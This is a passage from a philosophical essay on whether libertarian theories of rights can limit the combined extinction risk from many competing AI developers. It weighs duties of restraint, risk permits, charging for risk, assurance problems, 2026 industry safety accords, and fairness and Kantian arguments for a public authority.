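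This verdict gives developers a reason not to set up a council with real power. Without one, there is no group that could be responsible for the total risk, so companies could escape blame by refusing to organise.

Even where there is a group agent, we have to say what its members did wrong. Torpman imagines a coal company's board that decides by majority vote to extract and burn an extra gigaton of coal, which violates people's rights. If seven of the ten members vote for it, no single vote was necessary or sufficient, as with the giant gun. The same problem would arise even with only one AI developer, if its board voted to run a 4.9% risk. So an individualist who wants to say that the board members did wrong can't require that each of them separately crossed a boundary.

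Torpman's easiest solution is for the members to agree in advance how they will share responsibility, because libertarians let people take on duties by contract. He also suggests that people share responsibility when they implicitly authorize what a group does, by freely interacting with it and not opposing it. This would cover the board members who voted for the coal, and might also cover customers and investors. But it doesn't help much with ten rival companies. Even if one of them authorizes another's work by buying its products, it authorizes a 0.5% risk, which the threshold permits.

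### Each developer that refuses a common limit

Developers might also do wrong by refusing to help keep the total risk down. Kahn defends duties of this kind for harms that result from many uncoordinated acts, such as climate change, gentrification and excessive financial risk. She starts from the problem that people should be protected from such harms, but no single agent seems to have a duty to prevent them. She thinks governments are best placed to solve this problem, because they can assign duties to everyone and enforce them. But some of these harms cross borders, and governments often fail to act.

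In such cases, Kahn thinks individuals have a duty of collectivization, which requires them to respond to one another with a view to creating bodies that will prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. If serious harm is likely before such a body exists, they also have a duty of restraint, which requires them to avoid acts likely to combine with other people's to cause the harm, as long as holding back could help prevent it.

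The ten developers would need both a duty to cooperate and a duty of restraint. Suppose each sincerely offers to accept a limit once the others do and attends every meeting, but continues its work in the meantime. None of them has refused to cooperate, but the teacher still faces a 4.9% risk. Without a duty of restraint, she would have no complaint against any of them while the talks lasted.

Once there is a limit, a developer could act wrongly by exceeding its share even if its own risk was still below 1%. Edwards explains how a justified ban can make harmless acts wrong. An expert driver who speeds on an empty road may endanger nobody. But a law against dangerous driving alone would not slow down novices who think they are experts, so the law may need to ban all speeding. If the burden on safe drivers is reasonably low, Edwards thinks the ban may be morally justified, and the expert then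 acts wrongly by breaking it. AI developers may also be too confident in their own work, but closing a company is a much heavier burden than driving at the speed limit. Nozick would also ask who had the authority to impose the ban.

A libertarian may object that a duty to build institutions is a duty to help other people. As Torpman explains, libertarians think nobody starts out with a right to such help. They do accept duties that depend on what a person has already done, such as a duty to compensate someone after crossing their boundary. The developers' duty could also be conditional, so that a developer may impose a 0.5% risk only if it accepts a share of a common limit. A company that doesn't want to attend meetings or negotiate can fulfil this duty by stopping, so nobody forces it to work for the teacher.

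This is the most promising of the five verdicts for an individualist. The first two developers don't become violators just because a third arrives, provided they are willing to reduce their risk. No developer gains a permanent advantage by starting early, and companies can't escape blame by refusing to organise. The teacher can complain to a particular developer about something it did or refused to do. Her complaint can be clear even if nobody knows exactly what that developer's share should be, since a company that rejects every limit has clearly refused to do its share.

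A duty to accept a common limit requires giving up Rabinowitz's independence principle, because the duty exists only when other people are also creating risks. A lone developer with a risk of 0.5% would have no common limit to accept. Rabinowitz would give up the principle anyway, since people often have to bear risks from several others at once. An individualist can also give it up and still judge each developer by its own choices, as long as the circumstances of those choices include what its rivals are doing.

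### When developers know and say so

Suppose the developers know about one another's work and say publicly that their combined pace is dangerous. Neither fact matters under the independence principle, because companies that know everything about their rivals still count as independent if they have not agreed to coordinate.

If the principle is false, knowledge can matter because it removes an excuse. A third developer with no way of discovering two secret projects could not know that it would take the total above 1%. Torpman notes that some philosophers would excuse a boundary crossing that the agent could not have foreseen. A developer that knows about its rivals has no such excuse. Lercher's account forbids reckless risks, so knowledge might even make a permissible risk impermissible, though he doesn't discuss cases in which the danger comes from the total.

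Publicly calling the AI race dangerous does not excuse a developer that races as fast as its rivals. Torpman thinks that people who object to the meat industry's effects on the climate but readily eat meat still authorize what the industry does, because they cooperate with it whatever they say. By the same reasoning, the developer has not distanced itself from the danger.

Torpman makes an exception for people who take part in order to hinder the outcome. A developer might claim this exception by saying that it competes in order to make AI safer. The claim would be more believable if the developer also did things that gave up its lead, such as slowing down when it was ahead or giving its best safety methods to rivals.

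Warnings matter most if developers have a duty to accept a common limit. A developer that says the pace is dangerous hasn't promised to slow down, so it hasn't made the kind of contract that libertarians would consider binding. But it has shown that it sees the reason for a limit, and the others learn that they may have a partner. If all ten have said publicly that they would slow down together, none can justify refusing to negotiate by claiming that the others would never agree.

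## Limits built from individual rights and voluntary agreement

A duty to accept a common limit has little effect until someone sets that limit. Under Rabinowitz's force principle, whoever enforces the limit may use only powers that a person acting alone could have. Even in a state of nature, people may defend themselves, acquire property, charge others for permission and make agreements. Each of these powers could help limit the total risk.

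### Pooled defence

The teacher in Lima may resist an attacker who imposes a 4.9% risk to her life, and she may hire an agency to resist for her. If she may also resist when the same risk comes from ten developers combined, her agency could limit the total risk using only powers that its clients have.

The agency would need only one client. More clients would make it stronger, but they would not strengthen the teacher's claim. Nor can people who welcome the risk cancel her claim. A dying patient who hopes that AI will find a cure may accept a 4.9% risk for himself, but not for her. Pooled defence would therefore be very powerful, since one person could have most of the world's AI projects closed by withholding consent.

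But the agency must use force against particular developers, and none of them exceeds the 1% threshold alone. Philosophers of self-defence discuss a similar problem about people who contribute only a little to a threat. They ask who is *liable* to defensive force, meaning who has lost the right not to have it used against them.

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for a wrongful threat. He imagines a driver who maintains her car well and drives carefully, but a freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable to defensive force because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk of killing someone. A developer that knowingly runs a 0.5% risk seems at least as responsible.

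But the driver becomes liable when the car is heading for the pedestrian, not when she leaves home. If developers too are liable only when they are actually going to cause a catastrophe, there is a 95.1% chance that none of the ten is liable. Otherwise there is almost certainly just one, and the agency doesn't know which. There is a 99.5% chance that any given developer it closes would have killed nobody. Those odds could hardly justify killing the staff. Closing a laboratory does much less harm, so weaker evidence might be enough, but a strict libertarian would still ask how the developer lost its right to continue.

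Other philosophers ask whether the size of a contribution matters. Helen Frowe argues in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that civilians who contribute to an unjust war can be liable to defensive force. Victor Tadros, in *Causal Contributions and Liability* (2018), mostly doubts that people who contribute less to a threat are liable to less harm. If they are right, a developer can't escape liability because it creates only a tenth of the danger. Companies that knowingly supply its chips and electricity might not escape it either.

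Their arguments don't transfer easily to AI. Someone who makes ammunition for an unjust war helps other people do wrong, but under the threshold view none of the ten developers does wrong by itself, so none helps another do wrong. The agency can therefore draw on the debate about small contributors only if the total risk is itself an unjust threat to the teacher. If it is, adding half a percentage point seems enough to make a developer liable to closure, which is a mild penalty compared with death.

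### Choosing whom to stop

The agency needs to stop only eight developers, and Nozick thinks nobody is entitled to choose which. Ordinary self-defence suggests that this objection is weaker than it looks. If ten men run at the teacher with knives and she can survive by stopping eight, she may stop the nearest eight, even if she has no fair way to choose among them. Nozick could answer that each of these men is attacking her, whereas any two developers would have been innocent if the other eight had stayed away. But the comparison holds if the total risk makes all ten developers liable.

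Self-defence permits no more force than the defender needs, and this limit is harder to keep to when there are several defenders. Suppose two agencies each choose eight of ten developers to close, at random and without consulting each other. There is a 62% chance that they close all ten between them, and only a 2% chance that they spare the same two. The agencies therefore ought to coordinate, or people ought to join the same agency.

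An agency could avoid choosing among the ten developers by imposing the same limit on all of them. If each reduced its risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, the total would be just under 1%. This would work if developers could reduce their risk by testing more or building smaller models. But if nobody could build such systems at a risk below 0.5%, the limit would shut down all ten, even though two could have continued with a total risk just under 1%.

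People who stop a developer might owe it something under Nozick's principle of compensation. Nozick considers an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so those who gain from it should help pay for his taxis. But people who forbid a manufacturer to use an unusually dangerous process owe him nothing, because he loses only his most profitable way of earning a living, not an activity as common as driving.

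An AI developer is more like the manufacturer. Its engineers can do other work and its investors can put their money elsewhere, so the agency would probably owe them little. Nozick admits that such comparisons depend on how we describe an act, since the manufacturer is also just "earning a living". The principle covers what people owe when they forbid a sufficiently serious risk, but it doesn't establish that a 0.5% risk is serious enough to forbid.

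### Who owns the safe capacity?

The agency's task would be easier if developers already had recognised shares of the risk. Safe capacity is the amount of a risky activity that can go on before the total risk becomes impermissible. In the running example, it is enough for two projects with a risk of 0.5% each. If people can own land, perhaps developers can own safe capacity, and the agency could then act against those who used more than their share.

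In *Property Rights, State of Nature Theory, and Environmental Protection*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein describes two traditional views of how property begins. In the Roman view, land and animals belong to nobody at first, and people keep what they take. In Locke's view, God gave the earth to everyone in common, so anyone who takes part of it needs a justification. Both views let people acquire things without asking everybody else. Locke gives the example of a man picking up an acorn, who would have starved if he had needed everyone's consent.

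This reason for letting people help themselves does not apply to safe capacity, since nobody will starve if they are forbidden to endanger humanity. Epstein also notes that no person or small group was ever strong enough to take all the land, but the first two developers could take all the safe capacity in the world.

Locke's condition that enough and as good be left for others seems to prevent this. If one developer leaves room for only one more, the second developer takes the last place and breaks the condition. Nozick points out that this reasoning also works backwards. If the second developer may not take the last place, the first has left it nothing it may take, so the first has broken the condition too. The same argument applies to each earlier developer, so nobody may take anything.

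Nozick avoids this result by interpreting the condition more weakly, so that people may take things as long as others end up no worse off than if the things had stayed open to everyone. If safe capacity stayed open to everyone, all ten developers would use it and their staff would face a 4.9% risk of death. With only two projects, the staff of the other eight developers lose some income but are much safer. They may be better off overall, in which case the first two developers could keep the whole capacity.

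Reserving safe capacity for the first developers would reward them generously for arriving early. Epstein explains that the law usually lets the first person to occupy a piece of land exclude later arrivals, but gives everyone equal access to a river no matter when they arrive. Safe capacity resembles a river in that many people can use it and together overload it. But a right of equal access doesn't determine what should happen when there are ten developers and safe capacity for only two.

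### Dividing it into permits

One could adapt Dales's transferable pollution rights to AI by creating ten permits, each allowing a risk of 0.1%. Together they would allow a total just under 1%, and a project with a 0.5% risk would need five of them. There are several ways to hand them out:

| Method | Which projects continue | What the other eight developers get | How a developer might exploit it |
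|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | The first two | Nothing | By starting before it is ready |
| Lottery | Two at random | An equal chance beforehand | By splitting up to get more tickets |
| Auction | The two that bid most | Nothing, unless they share the proceeds | By bidding with money from careless work |
| Equal division, with trade | Probably the two that would win an auction | Payment for their permits | By founding companies that only collect permits |

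The lottery seems fairest to the companies, but it is easy to cheat. A developer with one ticket in ten has a 20% chance of being one of the two winners. If it splits into ten companies and its nine rivals do not split, the chance that at least one of its parts wins rises to 79%. Splitting up also helps a company in Rabinowitz's factory sale. An organiser could give tickets only to companies that existed before the announcement, but this would bring back priority in another form.

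Equal division has the advantage of paying developers that stop. Each developer would start with one permit, and none could run a 0.5% project without trading. Two would each buy four more permits from the other eight. People outside the industry might ask why developers should get the permits at all. If the capacity belongs to everyone, each of eight billion people should have a share, and even the two developers that continue should have to buy all their permits.

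Permits for amounts of risk reward safer work, no matter who holds them. A developer that reduces its risk from 0.5% to 0.1% needs one permit instead of five, and if all ten developers do so, all ten can continue. But an inspector has to measure the risk. If the developers persuade the inspector that they each run a 0.1% risk when it is really 0.5%, all ten will have valid permits and the total risk will still be 4.9%. The inspector would also have to know how the risks overlap. If the only danger were a 0.5% chance of the same hidden flaw in all ten developers' work, the total risk would be 0.5% and all ten could continue.

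The length of a permit matters too. Epstein observes that timber companies tend to strip public forests and manage their own more carefully, because they keep the long-term value of land they own. A developer with a one-year permit might likewise hurry to train as much as it could before the permit ran out. A permanent permit would remove that pressure, but it would not make the developer as careful as a forest owner, because most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no stake in the company.

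Nozick complained that Dales's proposal requires someone to decide centrally how much pollution is worth allowing. In the case of AI, an individualist can partly answer this complaint. If each person has a right not to face a total risk of 1% or more, that right sets the limit on total risk, and nobody has to choose it. A majority couldn't raise the limit either. Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction, can waive his own right but not the teacher's.

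This answer assumes that such a right exists and that it starts at 1%. Nozick doubted that the natural-rights tradition had any principled way to set that threshold. Even if everyone agreed on the threshold, developers and the people at risk would need an inspector whose estimates both sides had to accept. That inspector would have much of the power that Nozick did not want a central body to have.

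### Charging for the risk

Prices might limit the risk without anyone setting a total. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, has made a libertarian case for charging developers. He starts with pollution, arguing that a factory spreading lead dust over its neighbours should pay for the damage. If it might do more damage than it could ever pay for, it should buy insurance. Otherwise the owner keeps the profit when things go well and the neighbours bear the loss when they don't, which Soares regards as a kind of theft.

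Ordinary insurance can't compensate anyone after extinction, so Soares argues that developers should pay everyone in advance for accepting the risk. He calls this apocalypse insurance, although it works more like buying permission. A developer that couldn't afford the price would have to stop. Soares uses the idea to argue that people who believe in free markets can object to the AI race without giving up their principles. He has not worked out a scheme, and thinks the world lacks the institutions to run one. In practice he favours a worldwide halt enforced by governments.

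Soares would charge for even the small risk that an aeroplane imposes on the people below, so he rejects the idea that a risk below some threshold is free. Under the 1% threshold, a developer with a 0.5% risk would owe nothing, and no price would limit the total risk from many such developers.

If developers do have to pay, and each pays for the risk it adds, the total they pay depends on how the risks combine. The method works well in the running example, where each developer pays for about 0.48 percentage points and together they pay for 4.8 of the 4.9 points. But in the society that can absorb only seven developers' systems, ten developers would pay nothing, because removing any one of them would not change the risk. If two of them left, each of the remaining eight would have to pay for the whole 4.9% risk. And if all the danger came from one shared flaw, nobody would pay for it. To avoid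 these results, a court would have to assess the total risk first and then divide the bill among the developers, instead of setting each developer's price separately.

Setting the price is another problem. If a death is as bad as a loss of $10 million, a 0.5% risk of death costs each person $50,000. A developer that imposed this risk on eight billion people would owe them $400 trillion, more than three times what the world produces in a year. This would close all ten developers, including the two that the threshold would allow to continue. At a much lower price, all ten might pay and carry on. To keep exactly two in business, somebody would have to adjust the price until eight left, and so would have to decide beforehand how much total risk to allow.

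Developers might also try to pay with promises. Soares would let them borrow against their future success, so a developer could offer everyone a share of the wealth that its AI will create. This promise costs the developer little today, and it is worthless in the cases where people most need the payment. An overconfident developer, sure of its own success, would consider the charge a small burden.

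If people could refuse to sell, the total risk might be limited. The teacher might accept $50,000 for the first 0.5% risk and the same for the second, then decide she was in enough danger and refuse the other eight developers at any price. Her refusal would keep the total below 1%. If she instead accepted all ten offers with full knowledge, the 4.9% risk would not violate her rights. But she would need to know about the other offers when considering each one, or she might accept ten small risks without noticing how much danger they added up to. A price fixed by a court would not give her this control, and developers can't negotiate with eight billion people.

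### The assurance problem

Ten developers could negotiate with one another much more easily. Libertarians do not object to companies promising each other to stop, and each company could also stop without any promise. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But they compete with one another, some of them hope to sell shares to the public, and the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the people building AI were coming to believe that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could bear the consequences of slowing down alone.

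Companies that would sincerely prefer a joint pause face what game theorists call an assurance problem, in which each will stop if it is confident that the others will too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other side does.

Suppose a developer values a pause by everyone at 4, racing while the others pause at 3, racing while the others race at 2, and pausing while the others race at 0. Let *q* be the chance that all its rivals pause, and assume that a single rival that keeps racing is as bad for it as several. Pausing is then worth 4*q*, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Pausing is better only if

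*q* > 2/3.

With one rival, the developer has to be at least 67% sure that the rival will pause. With nine independent rivals, it has to be about 96% sure of each one, because 0.96 to the ninth power is only about 0.69. Ten companies that all want to pause could still race if each is only 90% sure of each of the others. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would then race even if it were certain that the others would pause, so they would need penalties for racing.

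Public statements are weak evidence of which of these situations the companies are in, because a company that hoped to race alone would also say that everyone should stop. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work. Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to do the same, which suggests that it doesn't simply want to race whatever they do. But it continued its smaller-scale research, so it gave up only part of that time.

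### From a letter to an accord

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the programmer Simon Willison, they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

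This is a sensible request for people who face an assurance problem. Before a company can promise to stop if its rivals stop, it needs a way to verify that they have. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control. The letter created no obligations between companies, since its signers were employees who could speak only for themselves.

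Amodei published an essay on 12 September with a plan for slowing advanced AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Each company learned that its main rivals were willing to support a slower pace publicly. This may have raised its confidence in them, but probably not to 96%, because none of them had yet agreed to let the others check.

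On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic then agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

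These steps concern each company's own models. Six companies could pass every audit and still pose too much risk together, just as ten developers can when each stays below 1%. The auditors could still help with the assurance problem if they were allowed to share their findings with rival companies. If two companies had agreed to pause, each would then have better grounds for believing that the other had done so.

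By 30 November, Amodei no longer thought voluntary steps were enough. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes the second part of his essay, published that day. He suggested that Congress consider requiring independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a 60- to 90-day pause before developers may use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to stop companies from training or releasing a model, because he thinks only a law can make every company comply. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

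OpenAI's proposal comes closer than the accord to a common limit, because every company would have to stop at the same point. But neither proposal caps the total risk, which would be greater if twenty companies stopped at the same threshold than if ten did.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that Amodei's rules would favour large companies, which can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. A libertarian should take this objection seriously, because a scheme designed by the first companies could end up giving priority to whoever came first. But if safe capacity is limited, any way of dividing it will exclude someone, and a small company can add as much risk as a large one.

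### Those who never sign

A contract can solve the assurance problem if it takes effect only when everyone has signed, because a developer can then sign without fear of pausing alone. But if all ten developers must sign, any one of them can block the agreement and may demand a lot in return for signing. If nine are enough, the tenth has a reason to stay out, as Nozick expected.

The nine companies could pay the tenth to stop. Nozick's view of unproductive exchanges would limit how much a company could charge if it had started its project only to be paid for ending it. A company that really wanted to build AI could charge more. But the nine would have trouble telling which kind of company they were dealing with, and each payment would encourage another company to make the same threat.

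They could also refuse to deal with the tenth. Soares would prefer to enforce his charges this way, by excluding developers that don't pay from trade with everyone else. This requires no right to use force, so it avoids the main difficulty in the argument about the ten developers. No developer has a right to another company's chips, electricity or customers, so a supplier that turns one away crosses no boundary. Even a libertarian who thinks a 0.5% risk is permissible can allow other people to refuse to deal with the developer that imposes it.

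A boycott might also need fewer participants than a pause. Suppose only three companies could make the chips that advanced AI requires, and that they valued the outcomes as the developers do in the example above. Each company would have to be about 82% sure that each of the other two would take part, whereas each developer in a pause would have to be 96% sure of each of nine others. One of the companies would still be tempted to sell to a developer that the others refused, perhaps at a high price. A boycott also wouldn't stop a developer that already has its machines and enough money to run them. Unless people have a right against the total risk, others would then be permitted only to ask that developer to reconsider.

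## Limits based on fairness or a common authority

Suppose one of the ten developers has signed no agreement, already owns its machines and runs a risk below 1%. Under step (3) of the argument, nobody may use force against it, because it has violated no right. Some philosophers think it may still have to accept a limit, either because it owes restraint to the people whose restraint makes it safer or because a public authority has the right to bind it along with everyone else.

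### The fairness principle

H. L. A. Hart put forward the fairness principle in a 1955 article, "Are There Any Natural Rights?" He argued that when people restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls gave a narrower version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It applies only if the arrangement is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

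Hart's and Rawls's versions of the fairness principle can differ on what an AI developer owes its rivals. Suppose nine developers reduce their risks from 0.5% to 0.1% each, while the tenth continues as before. For the tenth developer's staff, the chance of dying in a catastrophe falls from 4.9% to 1.4%. On Hart's version, the developer owes the other nine the same restraint in return for this benefit. Rawls's version also requires that the benefit be accepted voluntarily, which is doubtful here because the staff had no way to refuse it. His version would apply more clearly if the developer used the slowdown to take its rivals' customers.

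Nozick discusses a version of the principle of fairness close to Hart's. He notes that if people could enforce the obligations it creates, they could stop a hold-out from spoiling an agreement, and could even set up a government without everyone's consent. He asks separately whether the obligation exists and whether anyone may enforce it.

Hart assumed that if I have an obligation to you, you may force me to fulfil it. Nozick disagrees. Suppose I refuse to promise you anything until you promise not to force me to keep my word. You promise this, and I then make you a promise. I now have an obligation to you, but it is implausible that you may force me to fulfil it. Someone who wants to enforce the fairness principle therefore needs a further argument.

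Nozick also doubts that the obligation exists. He imagines that your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and start a programme of entertainment. Each of you gets one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and you enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take it, since you might prefer a free day to a year of broadcasts.

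One could restrict the principle to people who gain more from the arrangement than they lose by doing their share of the work. Nozick thinks this is not enough. You might gain only slightly while your neighbours gain a great deal, and it is unclear why you should do as much as they do. Or you might refuse because you want them to adopt a better plan, and joining theirs would make it harder to change. A developer campaigning for a limit on the risk of each project could likewise refuse to join a scheme that limits the number of projects.

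His best-known objection is about a person who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. Even if the books are good and the recipients have nothing better to spend their money on, they owe nothing. The thrower's claim is even weaker if he was throwing the books for exercise. A group can't create a debt in this way either. If nine developers slowed down only because training had become too expensive, they could hardly demand payment from the tenth for making it safer.

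### The ambulance and the broken windows

Rabinowitz accepts these counterexamples but thinks they don't apply to dangerous acts. He adds to the principle the condition that the rule must aim to make each person more secure against violations of the rights they already have. A limit on the risk of death meets this condition, unlike a neighbourhood radio station. He notes that the revised principle could justify some curfews and gun-control laws.

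He supports the revision with two cases. In one, you find a stranger unconscious in the street and hire an ambulance, and the doctors save his life. In the other, a storm blows out your neighbour's windows while he is on holiday and can't be reached, so you board them up to keep out rain and looters. Neither person agreed to pay you, but Rabinowitz finds it plausible that you may make them cover your costs, and he points to a similar view in a 1937 summary of American restitution law. You ask only to end up no worse off for having helped the stranger, so you aren't using him as a resource.

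He draws two limits on the principle from these cases. It applies only where some people bear burdens to prevent what the others themselves regard as harm, so that nobody can impose their values on anyone else. There must also be a good reason to proceed without consent. In the two cases, consent was impossible to get. With a risk that many people create, asking everyone would be very expensive. It is also often impossible to protect some people without protecting everybody, which gives each person a selfish reason to withhold consent.

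Those who cooperate can then make two complaints about someone who doesn't. First, he forces them to restrict themselves further. If the tenth developer keeps its risk at 0.5%, the other nine must reduce theirs from 0.1% to about 0.056% each to keep the total at 1%. Second, he gains a competitive advantage because he can take risks that they have given up.

These complaints are reasonable, but the cases don't give Rabinowitz enough support. The stranger and the neighbour couldn't answer, whereas the developer can answer and refuses. They also have to repay only what someone spent on them, while the developer has to give up some of its own work and could lose far more than the others spent on protecting it. In a closer case, you board up your neighbour's windows and then forbid him to use his fireplace because it might start a fire that spreads to your house. If you may forbid this, it is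 surely because of the danger to your house, not because you did him a favour.

Rabinowitz's better argument, which applies to Nozick in particular, is that Nozick himself needs an enforceable fairness principle. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who ban poor drivers without insurance must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. The ban would make everyone on the roads safer, but Nozick does not allow a protective association to tax them all to raise the money. It can only ask for contributions, and each person has a reason to let others pay. Suppose closing eight AI developers disadvantaged their staff so much that people owed them $80 billion, or $10 for each person in the world. The collection could fail even if almost everyone would rather pay $10 than face the risk.

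Nozick might reply that any acceptable fairness principle would be too complicated for people in a state of nature to enforce. Rabinowitz answers that people would disagree at least as much about what the principle of compensation requires, and Nozick lets them enforce that principle.

### A developer that would rather bear the risk

Suppose the tenth developer tells the others that it doesn't want their protection and would rather face the whole 4.9% risk than slow down. Rabinowitz allows nobody to opt out, even someone who offers to pay the cost of being treated separately. But he also requires that a person be better off cooperating under the rule than if nobody followed it. So the principle binds the developer only if it really prefers cooperating under the rule to having nobody follow it.

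A developer might be a free rider. Suppose it values a limit on everyone at 4, a limit on everyone but itself at 5, and no limit at 2. It gains from the common limit, so the principle binds it whatever it claims to want. A developer might instead be an enthusiast that values no limit at 4 and a limit on everyone at 2. Its staff regard death as a harm, like everybody else, but think faster progress is worth the risk. The common limit makes this developer worse off by its own standards, so the principle doesn't bind it.

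The principle is hard to enforce because an honest enthusiast and a dishonest free rider would say the same thing. Worse, it exempts the developer that worries least about the danger. The teacher in Lima faces the same risk whether a developer acts out of greed or enthusiasm, so she has no reason to care about the motive.

The principle also gives the right to complain mainly to the wrong people. The tenth developer would owe restraint to the nine that restrained themselves, but not to the teacher, who was never going to train an AI system and so has held nothing back. And if none of the ten developers holds back, there is no cooperation to repay, so nobody has a duty of fairness, even though the total risk is then at its highest. The fairness principle is therefore more useful once other developers have accepted a limit than before any of them has.

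Rabinowitz also objects that even if people may enforce a rule against those who haven't agreed to it, somebody has to write the rule, and letting whoever acts first do so seems arbitrary. One group might limit the number of projects, while another might limit the risk of each. He concludes that anyone who accepts an enforceable fairness principle should also accept a public authority.

### Rights that a public rule completes

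It is often unclear what rights AI developers have before a law limits them, though a libertarian may think of such a law as overriding a right they already have. Rabinowitz asks whether I cross your boundary if I plant a tree on my land and its roots destroy your sewer pipe. You own the pipe and I own the tree, but that doesn't settle which of us must give way. He thinks we may need a public rule to settle it, and that in some cases nobody can say what a person's rights are until there is one.

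If so, the rule can't bind only those who consent to it. Otherwise, people would have to respect someone's rights only if they had agreed to, which no libertarian believes. Rabinowitz also argues that Nozick's ban on aggression can't by itself rule out such a law, because the ban forbids crossing boundaries but depends on some other account of where they are.

Traffic law is a simple example. Everyone has a right not to be run over, but people can't respect this right on a busy road until they know which side to drive on. Nobody has a natural right that others drive on the left. Once there is a rule, though, a driver who breaks it wrongs the people he endangers, even if he would have preferred the other rule.

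The ten developers may need a rule for the same reason. Suppose the teacher has a right not to face a total risk of 1% or more. This right doesn't determine whether two developers should continue at 0.5% each or all ten at 0.1%. A public rule that gives each developer a share would complete her right, because she would then know whom to complain to and each developer would know what it had to do. The rule could also settle which activities deserve the elbow room that Mack wants to give people.

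Rabinowitz judges rules of this kind by their results. He suggests that the best rules would ensure that nobody faces more than a specified level of risk, and would compensate both victims of risky acts and people disadvantaged by a ban. If several sets of rules achieve this, we should choose the one that does the most good overall. He offers this only as an example of a principle that someone with Nozick's basic ideas might accept.

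The version in Rabinowitz's 1977 article omits the limit on risk. It requires compensation and impartial enforcement, and then ranks systems by how much good they do. The omission might matter little for factories, but it could matter greatly for AI, because compensation is useless after extinction and a legislature might think the benefits of AI were worth a 4.9% risk. Only the version in the thesis would protect the teacher from that judgement.

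### Choosing who makes the rule

In the thesis, Rabinowitz considers letting each person make a rule to protect himself. But several such rules could together stop all ten developers, just as two uncoordinated defence agencies could. He argues more generally that people need only one set of rules, and that separate sets may conflict or restrict liberty too much. So there must be some way to choose who has the sole right to make the rules.

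He favours democratic procedures, in which everyone can argue about the rules and vote. People tend to interpret a shared principle in whatever way suits them, and a vote gives each person some protection against this. A developer will probably find reasons to think its own work is safe, while someone with no interest in AI may give too little weight to the losses a ban would cause.

The outvoted minority must sometimes obey a law they don't think is best, because nobody could have the benefits of a fair procedure if each person obeyed only the laws they would have written. For example, a developer that favours a limit of 1.2% should accept a limit of 1%. But Rabinowitz doesn't think people have to obey laws that are "way off the mark", so the teacher would not have to accept a law that permitted a 20% risk.

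None of this requires a large state. Rabinowitz points out that a state could protect people only against force, theft and fraud, as Nozick wants, and still choose its lawmakers democratically. He thinks bargaining without a common authority is worse, because the agreements people reach will reflect their power. A company with the best chips could demand most of the safe capacity, and the others might accept because they couldn't expect a better deal.

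His proposal leaves open who sets the level of risk. If the voters may choose any level, the teacher's protection depends on how they vote. If they may not, she has a right to some particular limit before anyone votes, and Nozick's difficulty in finding a principled threshold returns. The most defensible position is probably an intermediate one, in which people have a right against risks that are clearly too high, as 4.9% surely is, and a public rule sets the precise limit within the range where reasonable people disagree.

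### The Kantian version

Immanuel Kant gave an older argument for public authority, which the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reconstructs in *Force and Freedom* (2009). On Kant's view, each person has an innate right to be independent of other people's choices, as far as everyone can have the same independence. Nobody can fully enjoy this right in a state of nature, even if everyone means well. General principles of right don't settle every case, and if two neighbours disagree about one, neither has more standing to decide it. If the stronger neighbour enforces his judgement, he subjects the other to his private choice.

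Kant concludes that people need a public body that makes laws on behalf of everyone and not for its officials' own purposes. He also thinks that people may force their neighbours to join them under such a body. Someone who refuses to join wrongs others even if he hasn't harmed them yet, because their rights against him depend on his own opinion of what those rights are. A developer that rejects every common limit and promises to be careful by its own standards seems to be in this position.

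Rabinowitz wants an authority because it would keep the risk down and divide the burdens impartially, but Kant's argument for one would apply even if a private expert could do both better. Like Nozick, Kant denies that any private person may choose which developers continue. Nozick infers from this that nobody may choose, whereas Kant infers that people must create a common authority to make the choice.

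Both arguments are harder to apply across borders. The teacher has no vote in the countries where most large AI companies work, so a fair election there can't settle her rights. Kant thought states, like people, are in a state of nature with one another, but he did not think they may force one another into a world state. He proposed a voluntary league that any member could leave. If the ten developers are in several countries, even Kant's argument may leave the total risk to voluntary agreement.

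### The anarchist's reply

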